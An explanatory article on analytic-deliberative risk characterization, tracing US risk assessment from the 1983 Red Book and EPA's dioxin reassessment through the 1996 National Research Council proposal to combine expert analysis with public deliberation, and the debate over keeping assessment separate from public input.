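# Analytic-deliberative risk characterization: combining expert risk modelling with public deliberation

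## How United States agencies described risks before 1996

Analytic-deliberative risk characterization is a method of describing a hazard for the people who must decide what to do about it. Experts estimate how much harm could occur and how likely it is. Officials meet with people who may be harmed or have another stake in the decision to discuss which harms matter and which questions the experts should answer. The experts then address those questions in their analysis. A committee of the United States National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, proposed the method in 1996 to replace the way many federal agencies then worked.

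*Understanding Risk* (National Academies, 1996) starts from the problem that sound decisions about risk need detailed technical information, yet the officials who make the decisions and the people who live with them are mostly not experts in the relevant science. In many fields this causes little trouble. Few airline passengers understand aircraft engineering, but the public has generally trusted the institutions that oversee flying, food, drugs and earthquake-resistant building. It caused more trouble in decisions about radioactive waste, toxic chemicals and hazardous industrial plants, because many participants distrusted both the experts and the agencies. The committee thought such decisions were few but usually important, and it wrote mainly with them in mind.

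### The Red Book

Federal agencies already had a standard way of handling the dilemma, which came from an earlier committee of the same Council. Congress had ordered the study that became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which practitioners call the Red Book. Critics had attacked regulators' decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, and Congress wanted to know whether it would help to take the scientific work away from the agencies that wrote the rules. Quantitative cancer estimates were fairly new at the time. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dates its first large-scale use of them to 1980, in water quality documents covering 64 contaminants. The field also had no agreed vocabulary, so the committee had to supply one.

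It defined risk assessment as the expert work of estimating what harm could occur, how likely it is and how severe it would be. Risk management was the choice of what to do, based on those estimates and on engineering, cost, law and politics. Judgements about how much risk is acceptable, or how much it is reasonable to spend on reducing it, were part of risk management.

The committee then divided assessment into four steps. *Dioxin Risk* (1995), in Environmental Science & Technology, reprinted the EPA's figures for dioxin from a 1994 draft, and these show how the steps fit together. Dioxins are a family of compounds that form as unwanted by-products when people burn waste, make certain chemicals or bleach paper with chlorine.

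Hazard identification asks whether a substance causes a given harm at all. From animal experiments and studies of exposed workers, the EPA judged dioxin a probable human carcinogen. Dose-response assessment asks how the chance of harm changes with the dose. Here the agency estimated that a daily intake of 0.01 picograms (trillionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight would cause at most about one extra cancer among a million people. Exposure assessment asks how much people actually take in, and the EPA's answer was 3 to 6 picograms per kilogram a day, most of it from food. Risk characterization, the last step, puts the pieces together. If the risk rises in a straight line with the dose, the calculation for the lower intake is

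(3 ÷ 0.01) × (1 in 1,000,000) = 300 in 1,000,000, or 3 in 10,000.

The higher intake gives a risk of 6 in 10,000. The EPA stated its result more loosely, as a risk that might be as high as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

An official can turn such a figure into an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In a city of a million people, a risk of 3 in 10,000 per person gives an expected 300 cancers. Because the dioxin estimate was an upper bound, 300 would be closer to a ceiling than to a best guess.

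The assumption of a straight-line relation between dose and risk strongly affected the estimates. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the Red Book, explained that experiments cannot show the true shape of the curve at the doses that regulators care about. The largest animal study then on record used 24,000 animals and could measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by one per cent, while agencies often worried about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Assessors therefore fitted a curve to the high-dose results and extended it downwards. Several curves fitted the same data about equally well but gave different estimates below the tested doses. In one case, scientists used three models to estimate how much of a carcinogenic nitrosamine would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two of the models gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, and the third gave 2.7,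 which is 90 times the lowest estimate.

The committee counted 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where the evidence is incomplete and an assessor must make a judgement about method, often choosing among several scientifically plausible options. For example, assessors must decide whether to count benign tumours equally with malignant ones, and whether to base the estimate on the most sensitive species or pool them all. Some options make a substance look more dangerous than others do, so the choice depends partly on how cautious the assessor wants to be. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" and conceded that a scientist's reasons for them might combine fact, experience and personal values in ways that are hard to separate.

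The National Research Council committee recommended "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing a response. It placed some policy judgements on the assessment side, so the distinction was not one between facts and values, although later readers have often taken it that way. The committee wanted assessors to write down the basis for each judgement, and it wanted all agencies to follow common guidelines so that nobody could bend the judgements to suit a particular chemical. Congress had asked whether assessment should move into a separate organization, and the committee advised against it. It reasoned that the move would not produce new knowledge about chemicals and would make the work less responsive to regulators' needs.

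### A summary at the end

The fourth step, risk characterization, got the least attention. In the chapter on the nature of risk assessment, the committee wrote that characterization "involves no additional scientific knowledge or concepts". It allowed assessors some judgement in combining groups of people with different exposures and sensitivities, but their task was otherwise to merge the earlier results and describe their uncertainties. One of the committee's own open questions for this step fits poorly with that view, because summarizing the toxicology cannot determine which population groups should be the primary targets for protection.

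The summary was nonetheless one of the committee's main concerns. According to the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), most of the 1983 recommendations concerned the process of summarizing science for risk managers, rather than the four steps that people remember.

The EPA took the same view. Concerned about how reliable the public thought its science was, the agency issued a memorandum in February 1992 that gave its managers and assessors guidance on describing assessment results (EPA 1992). It reaffirmed that guidance in a policy that its administrator, Carol Browner, sent out with a memorandum dated 21 March 1995. The policy, printed in EPA's *Guidance for Risk Characterization*, defines characterization as "the summarizing step of risk assessment". Assessors were to keep it separate from any consideration of what to do about the risk, and to distinguish it from risk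 communication, the agency's term for exchanging information and opinion with the public.

Within those limits, the policy required every characterization to include a statement of confidence and identify the major uncertainties. Assessors had to use several measures of risk because readers had been confusing a one-in-a-million risk to the average person with the same risk to the most exposed person. Browner wrote that more and more people wanted enough information to judge the risks for themselves. She expected greater openness to bring more challenges and more meaningful public participation. But the policy gave the public little say over what the agency studied. Its only example of such influence was a hazardous waste site, where talks with residents might change which routes of exposure the assessors considered.

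### The dioxin reassessment

The EPA's work on dioxin shows what a summary could achieve with ample money and talent. The agency first assessed the compound in 1985, and Environmental Science & Technology traced what followed. In 1988 the EPA drafted a revision suggesting that dioxin was less potent, but its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, found no scientific basis for the change. Industry groups and others still believed that the agency had overstated the danger, and in April 1991 the administrator ordered a full reassessment. He expected it to take less than two years, but it took more than three. The EPA released it as a draft for public review in September 1994. In *Statement of Lynn Goldman, M.D.*, Goldman (1994) credited the work to more than 100 scientists inside and outside the agency and reported that the estimate of dioxin's cancer potency was "essentially unchanged"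 from 1985.

The reassessment cost $6 million, according to the 1996 National Academies report, and ran to about 2,000 pages. The EPA wrote a 96-page risk characterization to draw together those pages and the estimated $1 billion of research behind them.

None of this settled the main scientific dispute, which was about the effects of dioxin at very low doses. Both sides accepted that dioxin acts by binding to a particular protein in cells, the Ah receptor. In Environmental Science & Technology, the epidemiologist Richard Clapp and three colleagues, most of them from environmental groups, argued that the evidence had refuted the idea of a safe threshold and that the EPA should eliminate every source. A panel assembled by the consulting firm ENVIRON, with money from the American Forest and Paper Association, replied that binding to the receptor need not lead to harm, and that ordinary exposures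 were far smaller than those known to be toxic. If cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose, everyday intake carries a risk of up to several in ten thousand, but if there is a threshold somewhere above everyday intake, the risk is negligible.

EPA's Science Advisory Board, in its *review of the Draft Dioxin Exposure and Health Effects* documents (1995), commended the exposure work and the seven chapters on biology but was much more critical of the two chapters that mattered most to decision makers. The modelling chapter relied on the agency's default assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose, with no threshold, and the Board suggested trying models that allowed for minimal response at low doses. The Board also found that the risk characterization chapter tended to overstate the possibility of danger and did not fully identify important uncertainties. Science (2000) later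 reported the Board's complaint as one about mixing science with policy, which the Red Book was meant to prevent. The dispute over the threshold was still open in 2002, when, according to the congressional auditors' report *Environmental Health Risks* (2002), the EPA still assumed that no dose was free of cancer risk and the World Health Organization assumed that a safe level existed.

A better summary could have fixed some of these faults. More research might reduce the uncertainty about low doses, but a better summary or more public discussion would not. The dispute over the dose-response curve is therefore a weak argument, by itself, against the old approach.

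The stronger evidence is what people needed the document for. The 1996 National Academies committee listed the likely uses: permits for factories and municipal plants, sites for new incinerators, the clean-up of contaminated land, and policy on Vietnam veterans exposed to dioxin. Each of these involves many chemicals besides dioxin and many possible harms besides cancer. Residents near a proposed incinerator might ask whether it was fair to add another toxic site to a district that already had several, whether something about the local population made it unusually vulnerable to additional dioxin, or what would happen to the price of their houses. Even a perfect national estimate of cancer risk would not answer any of these questions, and the committee feared that intense attention to the estimate could distract from them.

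The committee was a little unfair to the EPA here. The 1994 draft covered not only cancer but also effects on reproduction, immunity and the developing fetus, and EPA's Science Advisory Board counted this among its strengths. Still, covering more biological harms does not address fairness or property values. The Board also noted that the EPA had described the non-cancer risks in a form that did not let anyone compare the benefits of different ways of reducing them.

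The agency also let the public take part. It held open meetings in 1991 and 1992, according to a later National Academies review, and Goldman described the whole effort as "an open and participatory process". People could comment on the plans and then on the drafts. Workshops on policy would follow in the spring of 1995. By then the agency had long since decided that the question was how toxic dioxin is and how much of it people absorb, and a resident with a different question had no obvious place to raise it.

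### Why the committee rejected "translation"

The 1996 committee's task statement, quoted in *Understanding Risk*, was based on the older view. It placed risk characterization at the point where assessment results are "translated into a form usable by" managers, individual decision makers or the public. On that reading, the scientific work is already finished and the results only need to be explained clearly.

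The committee agreed that science must be useful to decision makers, but concluded that translating an analysis for them helps only if the analysis already contains what they need to know. However well written, the dioxin characterization did not contain what a community needed to choose an incinerator site. The committee said that a decision requires "getting the right science" as well as getting the science right.

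The committee also did not regard the choice of question as neutral. A study of drunk driving that focuses on drivers may be flawless and still divert attention from the design of cars and roads, which the committee considered equally significant. Translating the results afterwards cannot undo the decision about which study to commission.

The committee also held that no amount of analysis could settle disagreements about how risk should be distributed. Suppose one policy leaves a single person with a 30 per cent lifetime risk of cancer and another leaves two people with 15 per cent each. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, so someone who cares only about that number will be indifferent, while someone who objects to placing a heavy risk on one person will prefer the second policy. The committee left that choice to the participants in the decision, with specialists supplying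 as much relevant knowledge as they could. It therefore gave up the idea of a summary at the end and proposed that the people who would use a risk characterization should help shape the analysis from the beginning.

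## The 1996 proposal to combine analysis and deliberation at every step

Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg edited the committee's National Academies report, *Understanding Risk*. Its opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, redefined risk characterization as "a synthesis and summary of information about a potentially hazardous situation" that meets the needs of decision makers and of interested and affected parties. These parties include companies, unions and residents with a stake in the decision, as well as people who do not yet know it will affect them.

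The new definition still includes a summary, but it changes who decides what will be summarized. The committee described that decision in terms of analysis and deliberation, which the National Academies' *Deliberation* defines. Analysis uses systematic methods that an expert community has developed to answer factual questions, and other experts can check and repeat the results. Examples include toxicology and statistics. The committee also counted interviews with residents, inference from legal precedent and the application of ethical principles as analysis because, as the National Academies' *Analysis* explains, some important parts of a risk have no valid measure.

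Deliberation is any process, formal or informal, in which people raise issues and consider them together. They may exchange views, weigh evidence, negotiate or try to persuade one another, and they need not agree in the end. Experts and the public can both take part in deliberation and in analysis. Scientific peer review counts as deliberation, as does an argument among toxicologists about which animal study to trust. A farm worker who describes how people really spray a pesticide is supplying data for an analysis.

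An analytic-deliberative process alternates between analysis and deliberation, since the findings of one analysis can raise new questions for discussion. It aims to produce science that addresses the matters most relevant to the decision and uses data, methods and assumptions that meet high scientific standards.

One of the National Academies committee's main examples of the difference was the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The federal government had spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive material might leak from such sites. Its studies convinced many technical specialists that Yucca Mountain was potentially acceptable, but most Nevadans remained unconvinced. The committee thought the two groups probably disagreed in part about which decision the country had to make. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had judged surface storage acceptably safe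 well into the 21st century, and nobody had fully compared burying the waste with leaving it where it was for some decades. A better estimate of leakage would not settle that choice, nor would it answer opponents' objection that it was unfair to send the waste to a state that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the nation's nuclear test site.

The committee kept the distinction between understanding a risk and acting on it because the distinction helps protect scientific work from political pressure. But it objected to applying the distinction so rigidly that experts finish trying to understand the risk before anyone else takes part.

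### Why people who are not experts should take part

The committee gave three reasons for broad participation, following a classification by Daniel Fiorino. The normative reason is that a government should have the consent of the people it governs, who have a right to take part in public decisions and to know the grounds for them. This reason applies even if participation doesn't improve the risk estimates.

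The substantive reason is that specialists and officials do not have all the relevant knowledge. Farm workers, for example, know best how people apply a pesticide in the field, which determines how much of it they absorb. An assessor who is mistaken about those conditions will misjudge the exposure, however good the toxicology is.

The instrumental reason for participation is that it may reduce conflict and make people more willing to accept a decision. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operator wanted to release krypton gas that had built up inside the containment dome. Neighbours strongly opposed this, and official assurances that the risk was minor did not convince them. The governor consulted two environmental organizations that represented the opponents' view, and approved the release once they were satisfied that they understood the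 risk and that it was acceptable.

An agency's choice of participants depends on which of these reasons it has in mind. In a project on the future of the Florida Everglades, organizers relied on scientists, mostly social scientists, who had worked with local groups and knew their concerns, rather than bringing in all the affected groups directly. The National Academies committee thought this worked well for getting those concerns into the analysis. It meets the substantive reason for participation but does much less for the normative one, because the residents did not choose the people who spoke for them. The instrumental reason is a prediction about how people will react, and the committee warned that deliberation can sometimes harden positions.

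### What analysis and deliberation add at each step

The committee divided the work that precedes a decision into five steps. In the National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, it explained how analysis and deliberation could both contribute to each step. Participants may return to an earlier step when they learn something new.

Problem formulation means deciding which question the analysis must answer. A town with nowhere to put its rubbish could define its problem as too much waste, too little recycling or too little disposal capacity. Waste haulers usually prefer the last definition. Analysis often first reveals that a hazard exists, as when chemists predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would deplete the ozone layer. Deliberation can bring out other definitions of the problem and show which ones people are likely to accept.

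Designing the process means deciding who takes part, what their roles are and how they can change the rules. Analysts can trace routes of exposure to find people who do not know they are at risk, and can check the claims of those who say they are. But analysis cannot determine how many seats each group should have or who should speak for future generations, so participants have to discuss these matters. In a project to rank environmental risks, California's environmental agency initially separated its technical committees from the wider discussion. It redesigned the project when participants objected that the experts might overlook fairness.

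The committee used an imaginary state agency to illustrate how options and outcomes are selected. Some wells in the state contain high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, and the agency is considering whether owners must install removal equipment before they can sell their property. It could study the effects on health, house prices, installers' safety or racial and economic fairness, but may not be able to study them all. A quick analysis of who drinks from the worst wells would show whether fairness is likely to be a serious issue. Farmers at a public meeting might ask how radon affects their animals, an effect the agency had not considered.

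The committee argued that outsiders can help even with gathering and interpreting information, the step where the need for them is least obvious. People who work with a hazard, such as coal miners or nuclear plant operators, can identify variables that belong in a model of exposure. Discussion can also help analysts decide which uncertainties to work on. The committee recommended value-of-information analysis, which estimates before a study begins whether its result could change the decision and how much that change would be worth. For example, scientists treated saccharin as a cancer risk because it caused bladder tumours in rats, but later research suggested that the same process may not occur in humans. Where regulation is expensive, such research may be worth far more than it costs. Participants may still disagree about whether a given result ought to change the decision.

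The National Academies committee was also wary of what analysts can claim about rare events. It cited a calculation by Freudenburg about an event whose probability is usually 1 in a million. Suppose that this figure is right 80 per cent of the time. In 10 per cent of cases the true probability is 1 in a billion, and in the remaining 10 per cent it is 1 in a thousand. The average probability is then

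(0.8 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.1 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.1 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/10,000,

which is about 100 times the usual figure. Nearly all of it comes from the one case in ten where the analysts were far too optimistic. Being too pessimistic by the same factor, equally often, hardly changes the average, so the two kinds of error do not cancel out.

Synthesis, the fifth step, brings the findings together for the people who will use them. The committee urged caution about techniques that turn every kind of harm into a single number, such as a sum of money. Analysts who use them must decide how to weigh harm to children against harm to adults, or future deaths against present ones, and people who reject the weights will probably reject the result. The committee wanted participants to agree in advance whether to use such techniques and for what purpose.

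A synthesis also does not have to be a single agreed summary. In a procedure that Ortwin Renn and his colleagues had used in Western Europe, panels of randomly chosen citizens watched videotapes of experts who disagreed with one another. The panels could ask for more analysis before recommending what to do.

### The negotiation over by-products in drinking water

The committee's most detailed example of analysis and deliberation working together is a negotiation that the EPA sponsored in 1992 and 1993. Water suppliers use chlorine to kill microbes, but chlorine also reacts with natural organic compounds in the water to form by-products, some of which cause cancer. The Safe Drinking Water Act required the EPA to set standards for contaminants, and the agency had promised in a legal settlement to propose a rule on these by-products by June 1994.

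*Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization*, an appendix by the National Academies committee, reports that the EPA did not think it had enough evidence to justify any rule it might propose and expected a challenge in court. Congress was also due to renew the Act, which the water industry found too demanding and environmentalists wanted to preserve. The agency therefore turned to regulatory negotiation, in which groups that might otherwise sue help draft the rule.

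An outside firm conducted more than 40 interviews to find out which interests were at stake. The EPA then proposed 17 negotiators and added one more after public review. Suppliers of chlorine and treatment equipment also wanted to be negotiators. They had useful knowledge but were strongly committed to chlorine. As a compromise, they presented their position at the first session and joined a technical advisory group, but did not become negotiators. The EPA also arranged for three experts to advise negotiators whose organizations could not supply their own.

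The negotiators soon disagreed about what the problem was. In 1991 the EPA had described it as a trade-off between two risks, since measures to reduce the by-products might leave more microbes in the water. The agency saw the task as setting maximum levels for the by-products, and it opposed any rule that would encourage suppliers to switch to other disinfectants. Some negotiators argued that suppliers could avoid much of the trade-off by reducing the organic matter in the water before adding chlorine. They could filter the water or protect the land that drains into the reservoir. The law favoured the EPA's version, because it allowed a rule about treatment methods only where measuring the contaminant was not feasible, and a separate rule already covered watershed protection.

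The negotiators listed what a good rule would achieve without first trying to settle this dispute. The rule should protect health, including that of especially susceptible people, treat communities fairly, suit different water sources and treatment plants, and be affordable and easy to explain. People who defined the problem differently could still accept the list, and the group later used it to compare proposals.

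Twenty-three specialists in water treatment briefed the negotiators at a workshop, and the technical group worked on the negotiators' questions between sessions. When asked to compare treatment methods, the group returned three weeks later with an outline of 31 treatment scenarios and results for ten of them. It also cleared up an argument about granular activated carbon filters by explaining that there were two main types of system.

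The negotiators also asked what each method would cost the country as a whole, and the technical group replied that it first needed better data on untreated water. The lack of data also affected the discussion of fairness. If every supplier must remove the same 99.99 per cent of viruses, a town whose source contains a thousand times as many viruses as another's will still have a thousand times as many in its treated water.

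The analysis did not show that either side had defined the problem correctly. New data suggested that watershed protection would help but could not control the by-products by itself. Because information was missing, the negotiators proposed two rules. One set provisional limits on by-products. The other, the Information Collection Rule, would require large suppliers to test their water for microbes, by-products and the compounds that form them. After a few years, the negotiators would meet again and use the results to revise the limits. Those who wanted stricter limits insisted on deliberately low draft limits for this second stage, so that everyone would have a reason to return. The National Academies appendix also lists a third proposal, for stronger treatment of surface water, which partly adopted the preventive approach.

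The representative of small, mostly rural suppliers had withdrawn by then. He never accepted that the by-products needed regulation, and he left when the others rejected his proposals. He thought his group would do better by appealing to Congress, and in 1994 the Senate amended the bill renewing the Act to ease the burden on small suppliers.

The committee gave two accounts of this episode. In its chapter on deliberation, it wrote that the party had chosen not to take part and that the Senate's amendments overrode the negotiation. In the appendix, it described the withdrawal more precisely and added that the bill failed in conference for unrelated reasons, so its amendments never became law. Still, a group that disliked the likely result had found a promising way around the process, and the committee worried that such success would alienate the participants who had stayed.

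By early 1996 the proposed rules were still under final review, so nobody could know whether they would make water safer. The EPA had known from the start that its data were limited, but the negotiation gave the agency a plan for collecting better data that almost all the parties accepted. It also led an industry foundation to commit several million dollars to research, which the EPA matched.

### Which decisions need this much effort

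The committee did not want to require eight meetings and months of drafting for every permit, and it wrote that extensive and expensive efforts were "only occasionally warranted". The National Academies' *Implementing the New Approach* described five common classes of decision.

| Class | Examples | What the committee advised |
|---|---|---|
| Unique, with wide impact | The Yucca Mountain repository | Often extensive analysis and broad participation at every step |
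| Routine, with narrow impact | Permits for small discharges; accepting blood donors | A standard procedure that a broad group helps to design and reviews from time to time |
| Repeated, with wide impact | Permits for power plants and hazardous waste facilities | Standard procedures for some parts, with changes where a case is likely to be controversial |
| General descriptions of a hazard | The health risks of dioxin; the effects of climate change | Care similar to that for unique decisions, and new ways to broaden participation |
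| Policies for risk analysis | Which dose-response model to use | Special efforts to find and involve people who may not see why the policy matters to them |

General descriptions and analysis policies can influence many later decisions, although they do not determine what to do about any particular site or product. For example, the EPA's assumption that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose affects the estimate for every incinerator that emits dioxin, but few residents would think of attending a meeting about that assumption.

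The committee did not believe that an agency could simply look up the right procedure by class. It recommended a diagnosis of each situation in eight steps:

1. Describe the risk and the state of knowledge: who is exposed, whether the harm would fall unevenly, how far experts agree and what more analysis might achieve.
2. Describe the legal mandate, including how much freedom the law gives the agency to listen to outsiders.
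3. Describe the purpose of the decision and who will use the risk characterization.
4. Identify the affected parties, any obstacles to their taking part and the likely public reaction.
5. Estimate the money, expertise and time required.
6. Plan how the different parts of the organization will work together.
7. Draft a process, with its participants, steps, products and rules for stopping.
8. Discuss the diagnosis inside the organization, with both the staff who assess risks and the managers who decide what to do about them.

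Under the fourth step, the committee listed signs that a decision could become controversial. Some people may gain while others lose, especially if the split follows existing divisions of class or race. The public may distrust the agency, or people may dread the hazard and be unable to avoid it. An agency that sees these signs should plan for more participation.

The diagnosis is provisional, and the committee thought one of its greatest dangers was that an agency would treat it as settled. The committee also said that those who wanted to restrict participation should have to justify it. This limits an agency's freedom to choose a short procedure, but the agency still carries out the diagnosis and so has considerable influence over the result. The committee advised the agency to consult the affected parties informally during the diagnosis and to let them discuss the plan once the process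 began.

### When to stop, and who settles the facts

Participants can always ask for another study or another meeting, so somebody has to decide when to move on. The committee called this closure and assigned it to the organization that prepares the risk characterization. The committee considered it reasonable to wait if some parties may not yet have had a fair chance to hear others and be heard, or if important information or concerns may still be missing. Once people have aired their views adequately, the organization may end a discussion that someone is prolonging for private advantage.

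The National Academies committee preferred that participants accept in advance the rules for ending deliberation. They might agree to a deadline or to a majority vote after a period of discussion. They might require consensus, which gives each participant a veto, or a "half veto", under which any two participants can jointly block a decision. A group can use different rules for different questions so that members are not forced to compromise on matters of fundamental importance to them.

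The committee assigned factual questions to analysis, not to a vote, and experts judge that analysis by the standards of their fields. The National Academies' *Principles for Risk Characterization* called for protecting this work from political and other pressures that could bias the findings. A vote could reasonably end a discussion about which harms to study or which action to recommend, but not one about how toxic dioxin is.

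The separation is incomplete, however. The committee also wanted deliberation to help choose assumptions where data are insufficient, such as the disputed threshold for dioxin, and to help judge how far to rely on the results. In controversial cases the affected parties would take part, so people who have no vote on the size of a risk could still influence the published figure through the assumptions behind it.

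The proposal had some protection against abuse, because the committee expected analysts to explain their assumptions, test whether they were reasonable and submit their work to independent review. These checks should exclude any assumption that the evidence contradicts. Where several assumptions are scientifically defensible, experts and other participants would have to choose among them together, but the committee did not say whose view should prevail if they disagreed.

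### The limits the committee conceded

Broader participation costs money and can slow a decision down. The committee replied that agencies often spend more later if they leave people out. Opponents may challenge the technical quality of a study in court when their real complaint is about a risk that nobody studied.

A hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, which had been controversial for more than a decade when the National Academies committee wrote, gives this argument some support. Draft results put the cancer risk to a nearby resident below one in a million, but the opposition continued. The EPA's main assessment began only in 1992, when construction was finishing, and many opponents concluded that officials had already made up their minds. The city's health board wanted measurements of local air, soil and crops, and had little trust in a model. Asking these people earlier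 what they needed to know might have prevented some of the dispute, but it would not have satisfied those who opposed all incineration because they thought it encouraged industry to produce more waste. The committee acknowledged that some of the detailed technical questions came from people with objections of this kind, which an assessment of a single plant could not address.

Strategic behaviour is harder to deal with. A party that gains from delay, or an agency that wants to avoid a difficult decision, can keep requesting more analysis or discussion. The committee encouraged agencies to experiment with safeguards, but it had no proven remedy. Deadlines help, but they increase the risk of what the committee called false consensus, in which a group rushes into a recommendation before it has agreed on the problem. Groups can also agree on something impossible, as when the government promised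 in 1989 to clean up the Hanford nuclear site by 2018, although no technology existed for one of the tasks.

A good process may also have no effect on the decision. California's governor rejected the recommendations of the state's risk-ranking project almost immediately. The law may forbid an agency to consider what participants care about most, and in that case the National Academies committee advised officials to think carefully before inviting people to participate at all. Poorer groups may need money or technical help to take part on reasonable terms.

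The committee acknowledged that there was "little systematic knowledge about what works" in public participation or in coordinating it with analysis, because agencies had rarely reported the results of their efforts. Its advice rested mainly on case studies, reviews of them and its members' own experience, and many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated. Its expectation that broader participation would often save time and money was therefore plausible but supported by little measurement.

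To improve the evidence, the National Academies committee proposed five tests of success: getting the science right, getting the right science, involving the right people, giving them a real chance to influence the work, and producing a final account that was accurate, balanced and informative. It suggested asking experts who represent the various parties to judge the technical work, and asking officials and the parties to judge the rest.

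These surveys could show whether participants felt informed and fairly treated. They would not compare an estimate with what later happened, so a process could score well and still produce a wrong estimate. For many cancer risks, nobody can make that comparison, because a few extra cases could not be distinguished from the many that occur for other reasons.

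## The case for keeping expert assessment separate from public debate

People who want to keep risk assessment separate from public debate worry that deliberation can satisfy everyone who took part and still produce a wrong estimate. They want experts to estimate risks without bargaining or public pressure, and democratic government to decide what to do about them. Two lawyers wrote the best-known versions of this argument. Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who later joined the Supreme Court, published *Breaking the Vicious Circle* in 1993. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, wrote about fear, group discussion and cost-benefit analysis from the late 1990s onwards. Gail Charnley, a professional risk assessor, defended her field against critics who wanted regulators to rely on it less.

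### Bargaining over the estimate

Suppose a company puts the cancer risk from its plant at 1 in a million, and the neighbours put it at 1 in 10,000. They settle on 1 in 100,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. No evidence supports that figure. If the company expects a compromise, it can start at 1 in 100 million instead, and the midpoint becomes 1 in a million. The agreed risk has fallen tenfold although nobody has learned anything about the plant. A judge who later reads the figure cannot tell how much of it comes from toxicology and how much from negotiation.

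Yosie and Herbst (1998), in *Using Stakeholder Processes in Environmental Decisionmaking*, found some grounds for this concern. They reviewed 29 cases in which agencies or companies had consulted interested parties, and interviewed 37 people with long experience of such processes. Most arguments were about the quality of the process rather than the quality of the science. Many groups also got too little help from scientists, who were used to peer review and published papers and seldom presented their work in a form the participants could use. Three industry associations paid for the study, and business groups were among those who saw the processes as a retreat from rigorous assessment. Yosie and Herbst nevertheless wanted scientists to work with participants throughout. Beierle (2000), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, tested the concern about lost quality against published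 cases.

Charnley wanted agencies to act as honest brokers of scientific quality. In *Precautionary Principle and Fear Threaten Risk Analysis, Public Policy* (1999), she mainly criticized the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible hazard before science has established how large the risk is. She wrote that precaution used without any consideration of risk "promotes fear and politicizes science". This objection to ignoring risk estimates leaves room for public involvement, and she said that an assessment supplies only part of what a decision needs. Her later report, *Democratic Science* (2000), was about giving science a larger role in decisions made with stakeholders.

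Supporters of combining analysis with deliberation can reply that they never proposed negotiating probabilities. The National Academies committee left factual questions to analysis, and the drinking-water negotiators referred such questions to a technical group.

The stronger objection to this separation is that an estimate contains value judgements before any outsider sees it. The philosopher Heather Douglas used research on dioxin to show this in 2000. In a 1978 study that regulators relied on heavily, scientists fed dioxin to rats and counted the liver tumours. Other pathologists examined the same liver slides for the EPA in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and the three readings gave different counts. Some slides are borderline, so a pathologist has to decide how much evidence is enough to call something a tumour.

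That decision depends on which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a borderline slide shows a real tumour, *M* the harm done by missing one and *F* the harm done by a false alarm. Calling it a tumour has the lower expected harm when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a pathologist judges that a lesion has probability *p* of being a tumour. If missing a tumour is as bad as reporting one that isn't there, the pathologist should call it a tumour when *p* is above 50 per cent. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The threshold therefore depends on how much worse it is to leave people exposed than to burden an industry needlessly, which pathologists cannot determine from their science.

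A defender of separation can answer that scientists should report *p* and let officials choose the threshold. This works for one or two important assumptions, such as whether dioxin has a safe dose, because an agency can publish a result for each alternative. It becomes impractical when there are many. Ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 different estimates, and the Red Book counted 38 points of judgement in the first two steps of an assessment alone. Scientists will make most of these choices on their own. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) argues that since researchers need ethical values throughout their work, they should be accountable to the public for how they use them. It also questions whether official guarantees of objectivity will restore trust. Congress attempted such a guarantee in the 2001 Data Quality Act, which required the White House budget office to ensure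 the integrity of the science used in policy.

A narrower version of the argument against bargaining still holds. Public values can reasonably affect how cautious an assessment should be, but they are not evidence about *p*. For example, once participants agree to use a cautious dose-response curve, they should accept the resulting risk estimate, even if it is higher or lower than they hoped.

### Fear and probability

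Sunstein argued that strong emotion makes people neglect probability. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance. Other people, asked about a painful but harmless electric shock, would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance.

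If voters respond to real hazards this way, a frightening but improbable danger will attract too much money. Breyer described a possible cycle in which an alarming story frightens the public, Congress passes a strict law, and regulators make cautious assumptions because the science is uncertain. Their high estimates then seem to justify the public's fear. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a similar complaint, that well-publicised crises had led Congress to write one new law after another. It cited a university official's claim that contractors had completely cleaned up only 15 per cent of 1,300 sites under the Superfund hazardous-waste programme, at a cost of $13.5 billion, a quarter of which went to lawyers. Those figures suggest that the programme worked badly, but they do not show whether the public was wrong about the danger.

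Better evidence comes from an internal comparison that the EPA published in 1987, in which its staff ranked 31 environmental problems by risk. The agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than they followed the staff's rankings. EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) presents a debate over whether Congress and the agency should rely more on such comparisons.

The reply is that the public may be answering a different question from the experts. An essay from NCEAS, an ecological research centre in California, describes two cases from food regulation. In the 1970s the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin as a possible carcinogen, but Congress passed a law to keep it on sale after a public outcry. In the 1980s the EPA concluded that too little of the pesticide Alar reached consumers to justify a ban. A public interest group then reported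 that children were especially vulnerable because they weigh less and eat a lot of apples.

It is reasonable to accept a larger risk from saccharin than from Alar, because people choose to use saccharin and get something they want from it, while parents did not choose to give their children Alar. So public opinion did not necessarily get the two risks backwards, though it looks that way. The group's point about children also raised a factual question, because an average for all consumers does not show who was most exposed.

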